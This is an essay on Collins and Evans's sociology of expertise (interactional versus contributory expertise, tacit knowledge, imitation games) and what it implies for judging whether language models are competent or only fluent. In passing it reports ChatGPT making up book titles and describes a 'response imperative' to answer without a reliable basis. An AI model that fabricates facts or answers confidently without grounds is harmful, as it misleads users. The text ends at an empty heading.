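# Telling genuine competence from fluent role-play in language model evaluations

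## Talking about a practice and being able to do it

In many evaluations of large language models, an examiner asks a question in words and the model answers in words. Such a test can leave it unclear whether the model has the ability that the same answers would indicate in a person, or only the way of speaking that goes with it. Sociologists were studying a version of this problem in people well before chatbots existed, and one of them used himself as his first case.

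Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has spent more than forty years among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, the faint distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. During the ten most intense years, from the mid-1990s, he attended most of the field's conferences and emailed its members continually. By the late 1990s, Collins (2016) recalls in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, he could talk fluently and technically with them about their physics. He had never built apparatus, done calculations or helped to write a paper in the field.

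*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of a heated argument from 2000 that gives an idea of how far this talk went. (Robert Evans is a Cardiff colleague with whom Collins developed most of the ideas below.) Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, whose detectors are 4 kilometres long. Collins was pressing the case of a disaffected LIGO scientist, who held that the project could not go ahead with confidence before more research on noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish gave what looked like a decisive reply. He said the prototype had already brought the noise down to about the required level, and the hundredfold increase in length would provide the rest of the improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which sends light back into the instrument to raise its power. It had not, and the large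 detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, and he classed such noise as technical, which meant that it was not fundamental and could be dealt with by hard work.

The exchange does not show who was right about the noise, and Collins took his general line of argument from the dissenting scientist. But he found a relevant technical question during a dispute, which he could not have done by reciting facts. His fluency helped him less when he tried to do some of the work himself. Collins and Evans say his later attempt to work out certain principles of data analysis was futile and perhaps misguided, and that it led to another heated argument with the physicists.

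In 2016 Collins could still describe fluent speech in computers as "a distant dream". Language models now talk readily about gravitational waves, nursing or plumbing, but a model that talks as well as Collins has shown only that it can talk about the work. Collins became fluent without ever having done the work, while the physicists he talked with were equally fluent and had built the detectors. A transcript of good answers could come from either kind of speaker, so an examiner who wants to know whether a model can do the work needs further evidence.

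### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans call what the physicists had *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. They call what Collins had *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a field's language and sound judgement in talk about it, gained through long conversation with practitioners. *Primary source knowledge* ranks below both, and is what an outsider learns by reading a field's papers without contact with its members.

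Judgement is an important part of the definition of interactional expertise. Collins points out that the managers of large scientific projects decide which technologies to pursue, generally without making day-to-day technical contributions, and that peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact technique they are judging. He sat in on committee meetings where physicists and officials of the US National Science Foundation made technical decisions. They did this by talking, and at most reported the results of experiments and calculations, without carrying any out there.

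Contributory experts need interactional expertise as well. Each physicist in a large collaboration masters one or two narrow specialties and coordinates with the others through conversation. Someone who designs mirror suspensions therefore knows much of the rest of the detector roughly as Collins does. The two differ in practical skill only in that one specialty, which partly explains why the physicist and the sociologist can be hard to tell apart in general discussion.

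In 2007 Collins and Evans arranged these and other kinds of knowledge in a "periodic table of expertises". Physics World's review, *Spot the physicist*, describes how its specialist row begins with "beer-mat knowledge", which is enough for a pub quiz, and moves up through popular books to research papers. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's outline of the table, uses an example from chess, where knowing how the bishop moves does not make anyone a chess player. The row runs as follows.

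| Kind of knowledge | How a person comes by it | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Picking up single facts and rules | Answer quiz questions |
| Popular understanding | Reading journalism and popular books | Follow settled science |
| Primary source knowledge | Reading research papers without contact with the field | Discuss the literature, with no sure sense of which papers the field takes seriously |
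| Interactional expertise | Long conversation with practitioners | Talk fluently and judge soundly in talk |
| Contributory expertise | Working in the field among its members | Do the work and add to it |

The important boundary in the table is between primary source knowledge and interactional expertise. Anyone with a general education and a library can acquire the kinds of knowledge below it. Interactional expertise requires time with people in the field, because published papers do not contain all the information needed to use them. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from a 2014 study, in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that detectors of the orthodox design could not detect the waves. One respondent praised its equations and figures and granted that the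 author knew how to write a scientific paper, but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author lists and citations stayed within a closed circle, and the argument belonged to an anti-relativity tradition that the field regards as exhausted. An outsider with only the paper could easily have taken it for an ordinary contribution.

A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the table makes sense when a single specialty is plainly relevant to the problem, but applies less well when several specialties compete over it. The objection is fair for public controversies, but it matters less when an examiner has already chosen the field, as the designer of an evaluation usually has.

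### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Most of what Collins learned in conversation and could not have learned from the journals is *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that nobody has put into words or that nobody can. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) adds a practical way to recognise it among scientists, which is that it passes between them through personal contact. The book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides it into three kinds according to what keeps people from writing it down.

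*Relational tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people could put into words if someone made the effort, or if they realised that it mattered. Collins's standard example is the TEA laser, which produces its beam by sending a very short electrical pulse through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. A considerable literature on the laser soon existed, but Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian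 laboratory told him that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Other gaps existed because nobody had noticed them. Circuit diagrams of the laser showed a capacitor with a lead to the top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so a builder with only the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, and the laser would not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This shortened the lead and kept its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) low, which gave the laser a chance of working. A builder could get this right without understanding inductance. Collins and Thorne explain that the builders only later came to describe the difference between the two arrangements in terms of inductance.

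The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that this example is one of knowledge. If the scientists had no idea that the length of the lead mattered, then the short lead was a by-product of copying and reflected no knowledge, tacit or otherwise. Collins's 2001 paper suggests a possible reply with its category of "unrecognized knowledge", in which one experimenter does something the right way without realising its importance and a visitor picks up the habit. Collins and Thorne also think that whoever first inverted the capacitor probably had inductance in mind. Thornton's point still holds for the people who merely copied. But whether we call it knowledge matters little for testing, because two builders might describe the laser equally well even if only one could build a laser that worked.

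Relational tacit knowledge eventually becomes explicit. The detail about the short lead is now in print, where any reader or program that learns from text can find it. Collins and Thorne argue that as long as a science is advancing, new relational tacit knowledge keeps arising at its frontier while older knowledge moves into the literature.

*Somatic tacit knowledge* is what a body can do although its owner cannot say how. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, gave a formula for staying upright. A rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve on the same side, with a radius r that satisfies

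r ∝ v² / α

so that a larger tilt calls for a tighter curve, and a higher speed for a wider one. Nobody can ride by working this out on the move. Collins adds, in a passage that Thornton quotes, that a robot with much faster reactions might, and he concludes that balancing is less tacit than it seemed. Thornton finds it odd that facts about a robot should change the character of what a human rider knows. Both can accept that a person may learn the formula by heart and still fall off.

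*Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living in that society. Knowing what counts as polite is an example. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which a person can reproduce by repeating the same movement, with a greeting, which has to change with the occasion. A greeting that is friendly in one setting may seem joking or hostile in another. No list of rules covers every setting, and customs keep changing. Even cycling is partly collective, since a rider in traffic has to know what other road users expect.

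### Performance and competence

People who design tests distinguish *performance*, what a person or system does on a given test, from *competence*, the underlying ability the tester wants to learn about. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A good electrician may fail a written exam because its wording confuses her, and a candidate who has memorised last year's answers may pass it without being able to wire a socket.

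The same performance can also be strong evidence of one competence and weak evidence of another. Collins and Evans write that a person can acquire an understanding of a practice through its language, but they mean understanding shown in conversation or in question and answer, and they explicitly exclude practical accomplishment. Fluent and accurate answers about lasers are good evidence that the speaker can talk about lasers, but how much they show about the ability to build one depends on what other abilities usually accompany such answers. Among human job candidates, such answers usually come with practical skill, because most people who can talk in detail about building lasers learned to do so in a laboratory. An examiner cannot assume the same of a language model, which acquired its fluency in another way.

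### How models are made, and what they play

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect a vast quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then adjust the numerical settings of a neural network, over trillions of tokens, so that it gets better at estimating which token comes next. The network computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats. This training produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. The training data is mostly written language, so it lacks most of the talk in laboratories and corridors from which Collins learned his physics.

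*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed the term *role-play* for how a language model converses. The model produces what a certain character or expert would say, whether or not it has the matching ability. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a short script before the conversation, with a description of a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say next. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object settles on one and keeps to it. A model, unless it records a choice somewhere, generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player asks for the final reveal to be generated again, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally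 well. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor in a scripted play, who has studied a part in advance.

Describing a model's answers as role-play explains how it produces them but leaves open how competent it is. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model playing a knowledgeable assistant stays in character best by answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. To play an expert convincingly before other experts, a model has to get many things right, and in some fields it may be impossible to keep up the part without having the ability. Shanahan and colleagues add that once a model can send emails or use other tools, the difference between pretending to perform an action and performing it begins to seem unimportant. Their account is explicitly about the base model, before the further training that commercial chatbots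 receive.

That further training is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how people ranked alternative answers for ChatGPT, and the developers used the rankings to build a reward model, a scoring system that stands in for human preferences. These scores depend on how an answer strikes a reader. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, programs that have to pass a set of tests, and formal proofs that a proof checker accepts or rejects. Over many attempts, the training strengthens whatever led to correct results, including methods that appear nowhere in the original text. Machines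 learned chess in a similar way, by playing millions of games against themselves, which Collins considers a little closer to how people become good at chess than earlier programming was. Training on checkable tasks resembles practice in that a failed attempt receives no reward, however well it is phrased. The sociologists' account of socialisation bears directly on whether such training can give a model what a laser builder gets from months at the bench.

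## The dispute over whether understanding can come from language alone

Collins's claim to have learned gravitational-wave physics through conversation rests on a more general view of how individuals relate to groups. Following the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, he and Evans hold that a society's concepts and activities make sense only together. *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) illustrates this with Winch's example of germs. Surgeons scrub their hands because they believe in germs, and the idea of a germ would mean little in a society whose surgeons still operated in bloodied waistcoats. Collins and Evans add what they call the *separation principle*. A group needs both the language and the practice, since nobody would develop a language of surgery without surgeons at work. An individual, however, may learn from the language alone, as most people understand why surgeons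 scrub even though few have done it themselves.

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, attributed this to the lion's body. Lions' knees do not bend as ours do, so lions would not share our concept of a chair. In 1996 Collins replied that the bodies of the lion's companions matter more than its own. He argued that a lion cub capable of conversation and raised among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do, because it would live with creatures that sit.

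The same reasoning applies to tennis. The language of tennis could not exist without players, but a person can learn it without playing. After enough years of talking with players, someone who has used a wheelchair since birth and has never held a racket could discuss a passing shot or a doubtful line call as well as the players can, though she still could not hit the ball. Collins also doubts that talk lets a person imagine certain bodily experiences, such as giving birth, even if she could answer questions about them convincingly.

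Collins and Evans turned the idea into a bolder claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, which states that a person with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become so fluent in a field's language that no language-only test could tell them from a contributory expert. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they offer it as a risky conjecture that researchers should try to refute. It is hard to refute because a person without practical experience who fails the test may simply have had too little conversation with practitioners. A pass is also inconclusive, since the person may have gained some of their understanding by watching or helping.

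Collins and Evans first relied on the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, and according to Sacks she spoke with complete fluency. Collins and Evans admit that his account is not a reliable foundation, because he was writing for a different purpose. They now think the hypothesis needs modification for certain congenital conditions that affect early brain development. They also suggest that the fluency of someone who has only the language would fade or become distorted without continual contact with people who practise.

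In some cases there may be no language to learn. Collins suggests that soldiers seldom describe the worst of the front line to people who have not been there, which leaves outsiders with no talk to immerse themselves in. Immersion can fail even when the language is available, as it did when Collins tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors from the talk of that field.

### What the body contributes

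Dreyfus had argued since 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat offered Madeleine as a counterexample. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because they could not be socialised. He and Dreyfus argued from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. According to Collins, Dreyfus held that a person has to be highly skilled at a practice to understand it, and accepted that a coach who had never played a sport at the highest level could not be good at the job. Collins thought this absurd. He pointed to successful coaches, and to scientific collaborations whose specialists coordinate with colleagues whose work they cannot do. His account of Dreyfus is not neutral, and the philosopher Evan Selinger had already objected to his portrayal in a 2008 paper titled *Collins's incorrect depiction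 of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*.

Selinger's own version of the objection is easier to defend. Selinger argues that Madeleine, who could not see or walk, still had a *generalised body* because she had a sense of up and down, front and back, movement and gravity. She could therefore extrapolate from her own experiences to ones she had never had. Collins replied that players and non-players have the same generalised body, so it cannot explain why a coach would need to have played. He added that if extrapolation had no limits, anyone could understand any practice and there would be no specialists. These replies have force in an argument about people but do little to show that a computer could gain understanding from language alone. Collins grants that a computer without robotic parts has no generalised body and may need one, though he complains that nobody has said how many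 senses one could take away before such a body stopped being enough.

Collins also came to think that he had agreed with Lenat too quickly. Many cats and dogs grow up in human homes with much the same company as a baby, and researchers have brought up chimpanzees to teach them language, but none of these animals has become fluent. Collins thinks this is because the typical body of a species shapes its brain over the course of evolution. Madeleine's body could do very little, but she had a human brain. He now says that his talking lion cub was fanciful. He distinguishes three senses of "body", which the following table applies to Madeleine and to a language model that has learned only from text.

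| Sense of "body" | Meaning | Madeleine | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual body | A person's own body and what it can do | Very limited | None |
| Generalised body | Basic senses, such as those of movement and gravity | Present | None |
| Species body | The typical body of a species, which shaped its brain | Human | None |

In 2020 Collins left open whether engineers could build a brain capable of human language without growing it in a body. His example of a sentence still beyond computers was "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big." A translator into French has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, which takes some practical knowledge of how things fit into other things. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. A machine can evidently become fluent in writing without a body in any of Collins's senses, although the people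 who wrote its training text had bodies in all of them. The separation principle allows for this, since it requires only the group to have the bodies and the practices. Whether a machine that is fluent also understands the practice is still disputed.

### Whether talk is enough without seeing or doing

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied how people learn a job, was a doctoral student of Collins and Evans and later spent a year with Dreyfus at Berkeley. In a 2016 paper, he and Francisco Lima distinguished learners who only hear about a practice from those who also see it and those who carry it out. They argued that the type of immersion determines how well a person understands the practice. Some of their evidence came from trainees, who found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Their more damaging objection was that there was no example of anyone gaining interactional expertise from language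 alone, as even Collins had spent years visiting detectors.

Collins and Evans (2016) replied in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that seeing a practice may speed up learning without being necessary for it. Outsiders who want to talk to experts have to go where the experts work, so they will see the equipment whether or not it teaches them anything. A visitor to a gravitational-wave detector mostly sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens, and Collins could not interpret most of the screens.

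Collins came closest to the apparatus in Tokyo, where a detector called TAMA had unexplained noise. Many people blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. His host told him that this was wrong, because one could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. When Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, Sanders gave up the scattered-light explanation. Sanders had not shaken the tube, and Collins cannot remember whether he had done so himself. The story is good evidence that a description can replace a demonstration for a listener who already knows a great deal about detectors, but weaker evidence that it can for a beginner, who might not see why shaking the tube was informative.

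Both sides also cited Madeleine's case as support. Ribeiro and Lima pointed out that other people fed, washed and carried her, that she could feel loved or sad, and that she took part in family life, so she was far from knowing only words. For the sake of argument, Collins and Evans accepted this description and conceded that they had been wrong to use her case to show that a person needs hardly any body. But they asked where her opinions about other people's lives came from, if not from conversation.

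Collins and Evans's best evidence is an experiment in which people who had been blind since early childhood passed as sighted. One of them gave a convincing answer about how precisely a person can judge where a tennis ball lands. This is close to the case that Ribeiro and Lima said did not exist, but blind people still walk, eat and handle objects among the sighted. A text-only language model is a purer case because it has learned only through language. If it could pass as a practitioner, that would be strong evidence that seeing and doing are unnecessary. It would also be a problem for Collins and Evans, because the language they have in mind is live talk among practitioners, and the model has had very little of that.

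### How much contact is enough

In 2014, Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argued for a broader concept of interactional expertise, based on an early definition by Collins and Evans under which it was enough to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They said that passing an imitation game could be an impossibly high standard for many researchers, and that a broader concept would help scientists recognise what lay communities and other outsiders can contribute. Collins and Evans answered that they had never required anyone to pass the game. They objected to the looser definition because it would include people who care deeply about a subject but cannot judge its literature. Their example is parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their children's autism. Without contact with the researchers, these parents could not tell which papers the field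 took seriously.

Another critique from 2014, by Mads Goddiksen, lowered the standard for interactional expertise in a different way. As Collins and Evans report it, Goddiksen treated interactional expertise as close to what students learn in a classroom, and doubted that the language of a practice has to depend on contact with practitioners. Collins and Evans reply that a teaching assistant is an expert in science as teachers present it, which differs from the science that researchers are still arguing about. They call the doubt about contact unconvincing, but they offer little evidence against it and say that the idea needs testing.

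The looser definition would not help assess a chatbot, because almost any current model can hold an interesting conversation with a scientist. Collins and Evans would ask stricter, more useful questions: whether a person could pass an imitation game, how long they had spent in conversation with the field's leading researchers, and whether they knew which publications were credible without being told.

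### What language models lack, according to Collins

Collins accepts that language models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, because they learn a language from its use, whereas older programs followed rules people had written. In 2024 he objected that models miss the first stage of human socialisation. A baby learns from a few trusted people who name things consistently, and Collins speculates that this gives the child its first sense of truth. School follows, and later perhaps a specialist occupation with its own closed circle. A model starts partway through the school stage, with the internet, which exposes it to every kind of opinion at once. Developers then use human judgements to correct the results, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

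He does not think the difficulty is a lack of consciousness. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read, and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. The child would be conscious, but it would have no guidance about what to read and would form no stable picture of the world.

Collins illustrates the result with ChatGPT's answer when he asked it who he was. It listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. A referee reported that a later version did not repeat the errors, and called the paper outdated. Collins replied that a developer could have fixed this fault by checking titles against a list. If the fix went deeper, he wanted to know how it worked, because it would show how a machine can make up for a missing upbringing.

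In 2026 Collins, Simon Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury described 13 weaknesses of language models in *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) explains two of its main ideas. The first is that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, which includes knowing when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. The second is that models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. The way models are scored during training could be a simpler explanation for this tendency than the lack of early learning like a child's. If the scoring gives credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", training will encourage guessing, and developers could change the scoring.

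Collins's survey about the fringe paper gives a more specific account of what a model might miss. Collins and Thorne set out eight reasons for ignoring the paper, the first from Collins's own understanding of how scientists learn and the other seven from the physicists. The right-hand column of the table below adds the written evidence that an outsider might use instead.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Possible written substitute |
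|---|---|
| Training in the field directs attention elsewhere | Very little |
| Unspoken aspects of style | Comparison with other papers |
| The reader has never heard of the journal | Citation records |
| The reader has never heard of the author | Publication records |
| The reader has never met this article or a similar one by the author | A literature search |
| The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | Publication records |
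| The author list and citations stay within a closed circle | Citation records |
| The argument is a typical anti-relativity one, and the field has moved on | Published criticism, if anyone wrote it |

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements largely by talking in small, closed groups, and that models have no access to these conversations. They accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the written record. As the table suggests, a model with a search tool could look up much of what the physicists relied on. But Collins and Thorne think that physicists would not accept a statistical measure in place of a sense of relevance, because a new idea has almost no written record when it first appears. The respondents were aware of this danger, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

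The career of Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection, shows that deciding which claims deserve attention can take fine judgement. Physicists gave a hearing to his claim that one type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne present this as the kind of attention a wild idea can get if its author has earned respect. But the same community ignored Weber's 1996 paper linking his early claimed detections to gamma-ray bursts, although a rule based on the author's reputation would have treated the two claims alike.

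Some summaries misreport the survey. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Collins and Thorne (2026)*, for example, describes a test of whether language models could reproduce the physicists' reasoning about fringe claims, but Collins put the paper only to physicists. He and Thorne did question models on other topics. One panel of models correctly answered in April 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism, and another failed to adapt a famous game-show puzzle to life after an apocalypse. They inferred their conclusion about fringe papers from what models are able to read. One could test it by giving a model fringe and mainstream papers written after its training and comparing its choices with physicists' choices.

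Collins and Thorne also expect models to start learning from speech, and they imagine one picking up gravitational-wave physics among the physicists, as Collins did. They think such a model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which they say Collins also lacks. This creates a problem for his wider theory, because he wrote in 2020 that fluency in a practice's language is enough for practical judgements as good as those of contributory experts. That claim is too strong if physicists need the apprenticeship to judge papers well, but if they don't need it, its absence cannot count against a model.

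### Interactional expertise or primary source knowledge

Training gives a language model an enormous amount of primary source knowledge, the kind that comes from reading a field's papers without meeting the people who wrote them. Its training text may also include forum posts and transcripts with some informal talk, but seldom the private conversations in which physicists decide whom to take seriously. The model lacks the continual contact with specialists that Collins and Evans think fluency requires. After training, its knowledge of a field doesn't change until someone retrains it or gives it newer documents.

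The answer may be different if understanding is judged by what a model can do. Collins defines understanding by success in an imitation game, to avoid having to settle questions about consciousness. By this definition, a model that kept passing demanding games about a practice would understand the practice, however it had learned. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed such a test in Finland. Yet Collins and Evans also insist that interactional expertise has to come from interaction with the expert community. The two criteria rarely conflict for people, since hardly anyone could read enough to make up for years of conversation, but they can conflict for language models, and their theory does not establish which should take priority. An examiner usually cares more about whether a model judges soundly than about how it learned to.

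There is also some evidence that a model can recover unwritten knowledge without joining the conversation. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes experiments in which models used examples of experts' behaviour to put the know-how behind it into words. The resulting guidance improved decisions, helped to narrow the gap between novices' and experts' scores, and did better than the experts' own guidance. This weakens the argument that models cannot get at tacit knowledge, at least where experts leave a record of their decisions. This method would help less with the fringe paper, because a physicist who ignores a paper usually leaves no record of doing so.

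### Competence by a different route

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf question the inference that a model lacks competence because it works differently from a person. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the mistaken assumption that if a model matches human performance by a different method, that method must lack generality. They give the example of a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the human one. Such a model is competent at addition, whereas one that has only memorised many sums is not. A tester could tell them apart by setting sums that the second model had never seen.

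The history of computer chess supports their argument. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because he thought grandmasters took in the whole board in a way that calculation could not replace. Computers later beat grandmasters by calculating. Collins grants that Dreyfus was wrong, but says his arguments helped people see that the machines did not play as humans do. That difference matters to someone studying human intelligence, which is Collins's stated interest, but much less to someone who wants to know whether a computer can play chess.

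Collins can reply that the rules of chess are fixed, while a community keeps changing its mind about what is polite or which papers are credible. He and Thorne expect machines to contribute most in what they call "hypernormal" sciences, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. AI systems have proved open mathematical problems, which fits this expectation to the extent that the rules of proof are fixed. Millière and Rathkopf's argument does not settle whether a model has learned a method general enough to keep up with practices whose standards shift.

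Anthropocentric bias can also make comparisons between humans and models unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that human participants may receive instructions and practice trials while models get neither. A base model can also fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias, judging a machine against an inflated idea of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Testers often treat a person's mistakes as slips, so they need a reason to treat similar mistakes by a model as proof that it lacks the ability.

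Millière and Rathkopf's criterion concerns the method behind the answers, which the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 cannot be revealed by the answers alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* he imagined a machine built for typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have worked out in advance a sensible reply to anything a judge could type at any point in the conversation. The machine searches its memory for the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block held that it had no intelligence and merely repeated what its programmers had thought of. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Under Collins's practical definition, however, Block's machine would count as understanding, because it would pass any imitation game that was short enough.

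Nobody could build such a machine. Suppose that the judge types 500 words and has only two sensible choices at each word. The number of conversations to prepare for would be

2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵⁰

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This does not refute Block, whose argument is about what follows logically from good behaviour. It does make good behaviour better evidence in practice. A real language model cannot hold a table of that size, so if it does well on many varied and unfamiliar questions, it must be working out at least some of its answers. On common questions, however, it may still be repeating something close to its training text.

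Examining the network itself can provide further evidence. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that the success of language models challenges several long-held assumptions about neural networks, and their companion paper discusses methods for probing the models' inner workings. An examiner who has only a model's answers needs questions that are unlikely to have been in its training data.

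## Imitation games played between people

Collins and Evans test fluency with a game in which members of a group make up the questions. They adapted it from a parlour game in which a hidden man and woman answer written questions while one of them pretends to be of the other sex. Alan Turing based his 1950 test of machine intelligence on the same parlour game. Collins was running such games in the late 1980s, when, he and Evans recall, he tried and failed to prove that women were better than men at catching men who posed as women. In 2004, he and Evans began using the game to test for interactional expertise.

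### How the game works

The basic version has three players, who sit apart and exchange typed messages. The judge belongs to a particular group, such as people who are blind. The *non-pretender* also belongs to the group and answers from experience. The *pretender* is not a member but tries to answer as one would.

*Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure. The judge types a question that a member should be able to answer but an outsider should not. Both players reply, and the judge compares the replies, decides which player is the pretender, rates their own confidence from 1 to 4 and gives a reason. The judge can then ask another question, and can use the earlier replies to choose a more revealing one. Most judges ask six to eight questions.

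Researchers score a set of games with the *identification ratio*:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

A verdict counts as right or wrong only if the judge's confidence was 3 or 4, and as undecided if it was 1 or 2. Guessing gives a ratio of about 0, and a ratio of 1 means the judges confidently caught the pretender every time. If six verdicts out of ten are right, two wrong and two undecided, the ratio is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Four right verdicts and six undecided ones would also give 0.4, so the separate counts are useful too.

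Evans and Collins often report a *pass rate* instead, which is 1 minus the identification ratio. The name is a little misleading, because the pass rate in the example is 60% even though only two of the ten judges confidently took the pretender for the real member. A pass rate of 100% means the judges did no better than guessing.

Collins and Evans play the game in two conditions. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes them using blindness as an example. In the *identify condition*, the judge and the non-pretender are blind and the pretender is sighted. Few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people, so Collins and Evans expect the judge to catch the pretender. In the *chance condition*, the judge and the non-pretender are sighted and the pretender is blind. Blind people talk with sighted people all their lives, so Collins and Evans expect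 the judge to do no better than guessing.

A researcher learns more from comparing the two conditions than from either result alone. If sighted judges fail to pick out blind pretenders, the pretenders may be fluent, but the judges may also have asked dull questions, or the non-pretenders may have given vague answers. If blind judges catch sighted pretenders under the same rules, the game can evidently expose a pretender, and the first result becomes more interesting. A high ratio in the identify condition is also ambiguous by itself, since people might be bad at pretending to be anyone else.

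The comparison has other possible explanations. Evans and colleagues point out that non-pretenders from a uniform group give similar answers, while those from a diverse group give a wider range. If sighted people's answers vary more than blind people's, a judge will accept more answers as typical of a sighted person. Blind pretenders would then have the easier task, regardless of how much they had talked with sighted people.

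### Colour-blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

The first games designed to test interactional expertise involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing another for reference. The theory predicts that colour-blind people will pass easily as colour perceivers, because they grow up hearing colour perceivers talk about colour. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes an interview in which Collins said that judges could not tell the two groups apart, and attributed this to the colour-blind players' lifelong immersion in the language of colour. The theory also predicts that people with perfect pitch will pass as ordinary listeners more easily than ordinary listeners will pass as having perfect pitch. Collins implies that both games came out as expected, but he gives no figures for either, and the number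 of players was small, so the judges' failure to tell colour-blind players from colour perceivers is weak evidence that the two groups are alike.

Blindness looked like a harder case. Collins and Evans write that they did not really believe their strong interactional hypothesis when they began these games in 2007. They wanted to find where it failed, and were surprised when people who had been blind from a very early age passed as sighted.

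Collins gives 86% for how well blind players passed as sighted and 13% for how well sighted players passed as blind, but he does not explain how he calculated these figures. If they are pass rates, the judges' identification ratios were 0.14 against blind pretenders and 0.87 against sighted ones. The figures could instead be identification ratios, 0.13 against blind pretenders and 0.86 against sighted ones, which would make the pass rates 87% and 14%. The two readings differ by only one percentage point for each group.

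On either reading, the results do not show that 86% of the blind players went undetected. If the figures are pass rates and no judge was undecided, sighted judges picked out the blind pretender in 57% of games, which is close to chance, while blind judges picked out the sighted pretender in about 93%, which is close to perfect. The difference is large, but it comes from a small number of players.

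The reviewer in American Scientist found these experiments "rather strange" because they treat the ability to see colours as a form of contributory expertise. Most people are born with colour vision and do not learn it as they might learn surgery. The objection weakens the case for extending the result to specialists, though it remains true that colour-blind people can talk like colour perceivers. Colour-blind and blind people have spent their lives talking with a majority who mention seeing every day. Someone who wants to learn the language of a science has far fewer years to do it, and has to find practitioners and persuade them to talk.

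### Collins among the physicists

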